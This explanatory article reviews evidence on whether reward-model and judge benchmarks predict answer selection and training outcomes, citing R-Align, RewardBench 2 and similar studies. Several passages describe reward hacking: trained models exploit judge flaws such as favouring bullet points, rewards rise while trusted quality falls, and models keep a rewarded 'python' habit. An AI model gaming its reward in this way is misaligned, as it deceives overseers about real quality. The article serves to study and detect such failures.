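When a developer uses a reward model only to pick among finished answers, the model that wrote them doesn't change, so test results should carry over more easily. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well they picked the best of several answers. The benchmark tests a similar task, since its questions also require the reward model to choose from several answers.

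A test that is less similar to the judge's use in training can be misleading. In Landesberg's study of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. When GPT-5 chose from four answers, it picked the best one 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement a perfect judge would make over random choice.

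Asking a judge to compare answers instead of scoring them reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. About 500 of those pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates both improvement figures. In a stricter test with four answers, comparisons didn't always help.

Accuracy on single pairs also overstates how well a judge picks from a larger group. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents became less accurate when they had to find the one verified result among four to seven flawed alternatives. Some decline is unavoidable. A judge with an independent 80% chance of ranking the right answer above each alternative will rank it above all of them 41% of the time when there are four and 21% of the time when there are seven.

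### Which tests predict training results

Results after training are harder to predict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on three benchmarks was almost identical:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
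| Right verdict for the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |

Researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with rewards from Qwen3-14B and once with rewards from RRM-32B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

The last row points to a possible reason. It gives the share of correct verdicts whose explanation missed the real difference between the answers, for example by praising bullet points when the better answer was kinder. A judge that rewards bullet points does well as long as the kinder answers also have more of them, but in training the model can add bullet points without becoming kinder.

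Lai and colleagues report that accuracy alone correlated only weakly with results after training, at 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score, which required both the right verdict and the right reason, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

The figures appear to cover only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, makes the gap much larger. Without it, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy then no longer looks nearly useless, though the stricter score is still better on all three benchmarks.

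The stricter score also depends on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. Much of the improvement after training was on benchmarks that language models grade. All six trained models with published scores did worse than the original model on a recent mathematics competition and on graduate-level science questions.

Other evidence suggests that benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to training. *RewardBench 2* found that training results depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. It also cites work showing that a reward model must rank the trained model's answers accurately and spread its scores widely enough among them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37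 with results after training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two competing benchmarks.

None of these studies tested whether coherence scores such as IPI or TOV predict results after training. Sage's hard tier imitates the answers a judge would see in training, but Feng and colleagues didn't train a model with any of the judges. A developer therefore has no direct evidence that choosing the judge with the best Sage score will produce a better model.

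### Checking the judge during training

Since no test done before training is reliable enough, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the reward is wrong on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a trusted measure of quality alongside the reward. If the reward rises while the trusted measure falls, the model is probably exploiting a mistake in the reward.

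If the judge compares answers, these checks should include answers from before training, because mistakes like the biased judge's rarely appear when both answers are new.

Developers can also use a trusted check as part of the reward. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct reward at one step in ten, models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required the correct reward at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.
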